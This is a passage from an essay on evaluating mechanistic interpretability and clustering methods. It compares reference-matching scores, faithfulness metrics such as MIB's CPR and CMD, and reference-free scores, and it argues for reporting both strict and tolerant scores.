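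The main objection is that the valid grouping and the wrong one get the same NMI (normalized mutual information), as the first row of the table shows. Both answers split the half adder's two gates and put one of them with the NOT, so their tables of overlaps with the reference are identical. Any other partition score that uses only those overlaps would also tie them.

A neural network circuit can contain nearly all the components in the reference answer and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) examined circuits that edge attribution patching (EAP) found in GPT-2 small. For indirect object identification, the smallest circuit with at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task that asks for an end year later than a given start year, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness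 of 51%. A circuit with high overlap can fail because it lacks a connection that the rest of the circuit depends on. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed largely because they left out the edge from the input to the first MLP.

Hanna and colleagues also tested each task's circuit on other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but most of the information came from the extremes. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming a word's category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

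Chen and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in two accurate circuits that shared almost no edges. A benchmark that measures only overlap can therefore give a high score to a circuit that doesn't work and a low score to one that does.

### Several references from several experts

Software engineers have the same problem when they recover a program's architecture by dividing its files into subsystems. They usually score a method against an expert's "authoritative decomposition". *On the Comparability of Software Clustering Algorithms* (Shtern and Tzerpos, 2010) points out that a system has many equally valid decompositions, because people divide it with different aims, and that scoring against only one can bias the comparison.

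Scoring an answer by its best match among several references addresses this problem. In the half adder example, the four designers could have produced three different groupings. With all three as references, the valid answer scores 1 and the wrong one still scores 0.27.

Someone has to write the list, though, and suitable experts can be hard to find. *Software Module Clustering* (2020), a literature review, notes this problem especially for open-source and legacy systems, although it says expert decompositions tend to be good. Experts may also rely on the kind of method being tested. According to *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019), existing recovery techniques helped produce some of the "ground-truth" architectures that researchers use to test such techniques.

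Adding an answer to the list can also raise scores, including those of wrong answers, but never lower them. If a fifth designer had put each of the three gates in its own module, the wrong grouping's best NMI would rise from 0.27 to 0.73. A benchmark that accepts partial matches therefore needs strict criteria for what goes on the list.

Choosing a single reference to suit each method takes less work. *Feature-Gathering Dependency-Based Software Clustering Using Dedication and Modularity* (2013) reports that scores can vary heavily with the reference decomposition, and recommends using one that fits the method's objective. This is fair to a method that aims to group code by feature, but it prevents comparison with a method that has a different aim. Developers could also choose the reference after seeing the scores.

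Shtern and Tzerpos (2011), in *Evaluating software clustering using multiple simulated authoritative decompositions*, proposed a tool called LimSim. According to York University's *LimSim* page, the tool starts with one system's dependency graph and one authoritative decomposition. It makes many small random changes to the graph and matching changes to the decomposition, so that the new decomposition is still authoritative for the new graph. Repeating this produces many simulated systems with one reference each, so LimSim does not take the best match over several references, although the paper's title might suggest that it does.

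LimSim can show whether a method's score depends on accidental details of one system. But it derives every simulated reference from the same expert's decomposition. If that expert grouped files by feature and another would have grouped them by layer, the simulated references won't include the grouping by layer.

### Passing a test instead of matching

An equivalence test doesn't require a list of correct answers in advance. It works best for recovered code or RTL, where it gives full credit to an unexpected but correct program.

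The test is too weak for groupings, because moving gates between groups doesn't change the gates or the wires. The whole netlist stays equivalent to the original, so all three submissions pass.

The test becomes useful if each group must also match a part in a library. The library would include a half adder, an inverter, an AND gate and an XNOR circuit, but not an AND gate grouped with an unconnected NOT gate, so only the wrong grouping fails. However, the library is then effectively a list of accepted answers, and its author decides what counts as a meaningful unit. The test would also accept "an XOR, an AND and a NOT", which is true but gives an engineer no new information.

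### Scoring without a reference

A partition keeps every gate, so there is nothing to ablate and all three groupings reproduce the circuit's behaviour perfectly. A reference-free score for netlists therefore has to use some property of the groups, and the table shows two simple ones. Counting the wires between groups favours the AND and XNOR reading, and ties the designer's grouping with the wrong grouping. Counting the inputs that each group needs ranks the designer's grouping first and the wrong grouping last. Neither count needs a reference, but choosing between them means deciding what makes a good module.

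Software engineers have tried similar criteria. York University's *Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* describes two, that a method should give similar decompositions for similar versions of a program and that it should avoid extreme group sizes. Such criteria can identify bad answers but not good ones. The page gives the standard criticism that a method can easily satisfy both and still be useless for understanding the program.

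Neural networks offer more to measure, because researchers can ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses this kind of score alongside a known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, followed InterpBench and trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, on which they score methods by edge AUROC. Nobody knows the true circuits of the other four models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, so there they use faithfulness:

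f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here C is the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that a contrasting input would call for. If m is 4 for the full model and 0 for the fully ablated model, a circuit with an m of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one with an m of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.5.

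Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the aim, so Mueller and colleagues define two scores. If Cₖ is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the edges, then

- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk
- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and the benchmark estimates them from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. CPR rewards the circuit that scores 1.5, so it is suited to finding components that help with the task. CMD, for which 0 is a perfect score, penalises that circuit by 0.5, so it is suited to explaining everything the model does, including the components that work against the right answer.

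The difference can be large. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2, the method EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. When the benchmark instead built circuits from the edges with the largest effects in either direction, the same method had a CMD of 0.04.

CMD mostly reflects large circuits. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only about 1% covers those with at most 1%. A method could return useless circuits at every size up to 1% and perfect ones from 2% onwards, and still have a CMD of about 0.015. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, because larger ones are harder to interpret. Circuits small enough for people to study therefore hardly affect the ranking.

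Some of the benchmark's results look quite different under the two kinds of score:

| Method | Edge AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, indirect objects in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
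| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching has the best CMD in this table but a worse AUROC than random scores. It may have found a working circuit that differs from the reference, or it may have failed on the known-circuit model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow, and note that it tests each edge separately, which can miss joint effects. The two columns come from different models, so comparing them can't show which happened. Measuring faithfulness on the known-circuit model as well would help, especially at small circuit sizes.

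Later users of the benchmark have tended to favour faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The published results give CPR and CMD for the new methods but no edge AUROC.

MIB's other track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a given variable, and mostly scores them by IIA. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carried 1. Methods scored at chance on Gemma-2 and slightly better on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. The reference here is a researcher's hypothesis about the model's algorithm, so a low score may mean the hypothesis is wrong rather than the method.

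Faithfulness also has problems. Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. A circuit can also score well by leaving out components that lower performance. Hanna and colleagues warned that this might explain why one of their methods matched the full model on naming a word's category when circuits built from exact patching did not.

### Swapping components

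Faithfulness does not measure what each component does. Haklay and colleagues needed to score this when they tested a research agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that explains the parts of a circuit and groups those with the same role. They first compared its answers with published human analyses of six circuits, using GPT-5 to match each of the agent's explanations to an expert's.

The experts' labels undermined that comparison because they were sometimes subjective or incomplete. For example, in a task where a model tracks which object is in which box, the published analysis described a large group of attention heads as fetching the right object, but several of them didn't do so consistently. Claude could also list the heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification, with their roles, before running any experiment, so good agreement with a published reference may come partly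 from memory. When Haklay and colleagues replaced more than 70% of the experimental results with noise, accuracy on that task fell sharply, so memory can't explain all of the agent's success.

They then proposed a score that uses no expert reference. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair, they exchange the weights that control which tokens the heads attend to and, separately, the weights that control what the heads output. After each swap, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, and they average the two results over 40 examples.

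A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores (b − a) / max(a, b). A positive score means the head is closer to its own group than to any other.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Rank correlation with expert agreement |
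|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, so the score measures something real. But they score only 0.02 on coloured objects, and it is hard to tell whether the problem is the groups or the score. The agent's 0.30 on acronyms looks better than the experts' result, but the acronyms circuit has only eight heads, and 0.30 is the best of many runs.

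The score measures only how an agent groups attention heads, so an agent could group them correctly and lose no points for describing every group wrongly. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but have weights fitted to different inputs. Swapping them would then disrupt the model and make the heads look unrelated. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

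### Keeping only cases with one answer

If every system in a benchmark had only one correct description, every mismatch would be an error and the simplest scoring rule would be fair. This is the appeal of InterpBench and of netlists that keep their module boundaries.

The three-gate netlist would have to be excluded, so it has no score in the table. If its builder kept the module boundaries instead, the four gates would be much clearer evidence of a half adder and a comparator. Even then, another designer could have put the half adder's XOR and AND in separate modules.

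Few cases might pass such a filter. Of the small networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, very few had a single minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The cases that passed would also be unusual, so a method that does well on them may not do well on ordinary netlists and networks. I would use them to find out whether a method can fail even when the answer is unique, and use other cases to estimate how well it works in practice.

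### Does an explanation have to be unique?

How tolerant a scoring rule should be depends partly on whether a network's behaviour ought to have only one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues present both sides of that question.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation needs only to predict what the system does and let people control it. An engineer who wants to change the carry output of the three-gate circuit has to find the AND gate, and both valid groupings identify it. Work on steering often applies this standard. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) scored circuits by CPR and CMD, then used directions from the same analysis to change the emotion in a model's text. A classifier found the intended emotion 69.8% of the time with steering and 53.1% with instructions alone. This is good evidence of control, even if another circuit would have worked as well.

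The two sides argued over distributed alignment search, which looks for a variable along learned directions in a network's activations. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions along such directions can activate dormant pathways, so that the explanation misrepresents what the network normally does. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what purpose it wants an explanation to serve.

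That seems right to me, but the pragmatic standard needs a stated range of inputs. The sorting program that checks only for equal differences predicts a correct network's answer on almost every list, but not all. Someone who uses an explanation to anticipate rare failures has a practical reason to care which explanation is true.

Under the stricter view, an explanation must account for what it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction covers every state of the network and requires a causal justification for each excluded component, whereas IIA as researchers now use it does not. In the first 3x + 2 network, an answer that named only node a would fail because it omits node b's contribution.

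Completeness is a related requirement. Suppose a network runs two copies of a procedure, and either is enough to do the task. A circuit with one copy is faithful. But if we ablate that copy in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still works, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Only a circuit with both copies passes this test. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits can be equally faithful, but expect one that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". They also say that testing completeness takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which ablations to choose.

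Strict criteria are also hard to apply in practice, because excluded components usually have some effect, as they did with the circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small. If they had to have no effect, the explanation would need to include most of the network, and any threshold above zero is somewhat arbitrary.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation yields a unique answer. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. The two valid groupings of the three gates are equally simple by any obvious count. Simplicity can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that the full network didn't depend on.

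It may be impossible to guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also discuss a proposal by Vilas and colleagues to test each explanation against many criteria at several levels. This would make an explanation more trustworthy even if it isn't the only one.

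### Reporting a strict and a tolerant score

I think most benchmarks should report two scores, as in the last row of the table. The strict score is the match to the designer's grouping, and the tolerant score is the best match to any grouping on the list. Together they separate all three submissions, which the strict score alone can't do. A method with a low strict score and a high tolerant score has found a good description that differs from the designer's.

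The tolerant score must be able to reject the wrong answer. If the benchmark tested the whole netlist for equivalence instead of using the list, the valid and wrong groupings would both get 0.27 and a pass.

Trivial answers are the larger risk. Every tolerant rule in the table gives full marks either to putting all the gates in one group or to putting each gate in its own. (The list of references includes the single group because one designer wrote a single module.) One group is a sensible answer for three gates but uninformative for a whole chip. Similarly, the full network is a perfectly faithful circuit. Vague language can also earn undeserved credit. In the comparison by Haklay and colleagues, one circuit had only two expert descriptions to match, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

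Benchmark builders can limit this by fixing the accepted level of detail before anyone submits, by penalizing size as CPR and CMD do, and by publishing the scores of the empty answers. Publishing those scores takes almost no effort.

The two numbers can also measure different kinds of error, rather than being strict and tolerant versions of the same score. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026) reports "lumping" and "splitting" errors separately for the task of sorting papers among authors who share a name. For lumping, it counts the extra true groups in each recovered group, as a share of the groups involved, and averages over the recovered groups. For splitting, it swaps the roles of true and recovered groups. In the earlier 12-gate example, merging the adder and subtractor gives a lumping error of 0.25 and a splitting error of 0. Those figures would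 be the same if each module had 32 gates, so the penalty for a merge doesn't grow with module size, but one misplaced gate counts as much as half a module.

For neural networks, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports six diagnostics, because a single faithfulness score depends so much on the ablation. Having more diagnostics makes it harder to say which method is best, and authors may emphasise whichever one favours their own method. MIB has a milder version of this problem because it ranks methods separately on CPR and CMD.

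A reference can also require some edges and make others optional. Makou and colleagues recommend running a discovery method several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. A benchmark could require those edges and neither reward nor penalise the ones that only some runs find, provided the final circuit still passes a faithfulness test. The required edges would depend on the discovery method, so the benchmark's builders would need to use more than one.
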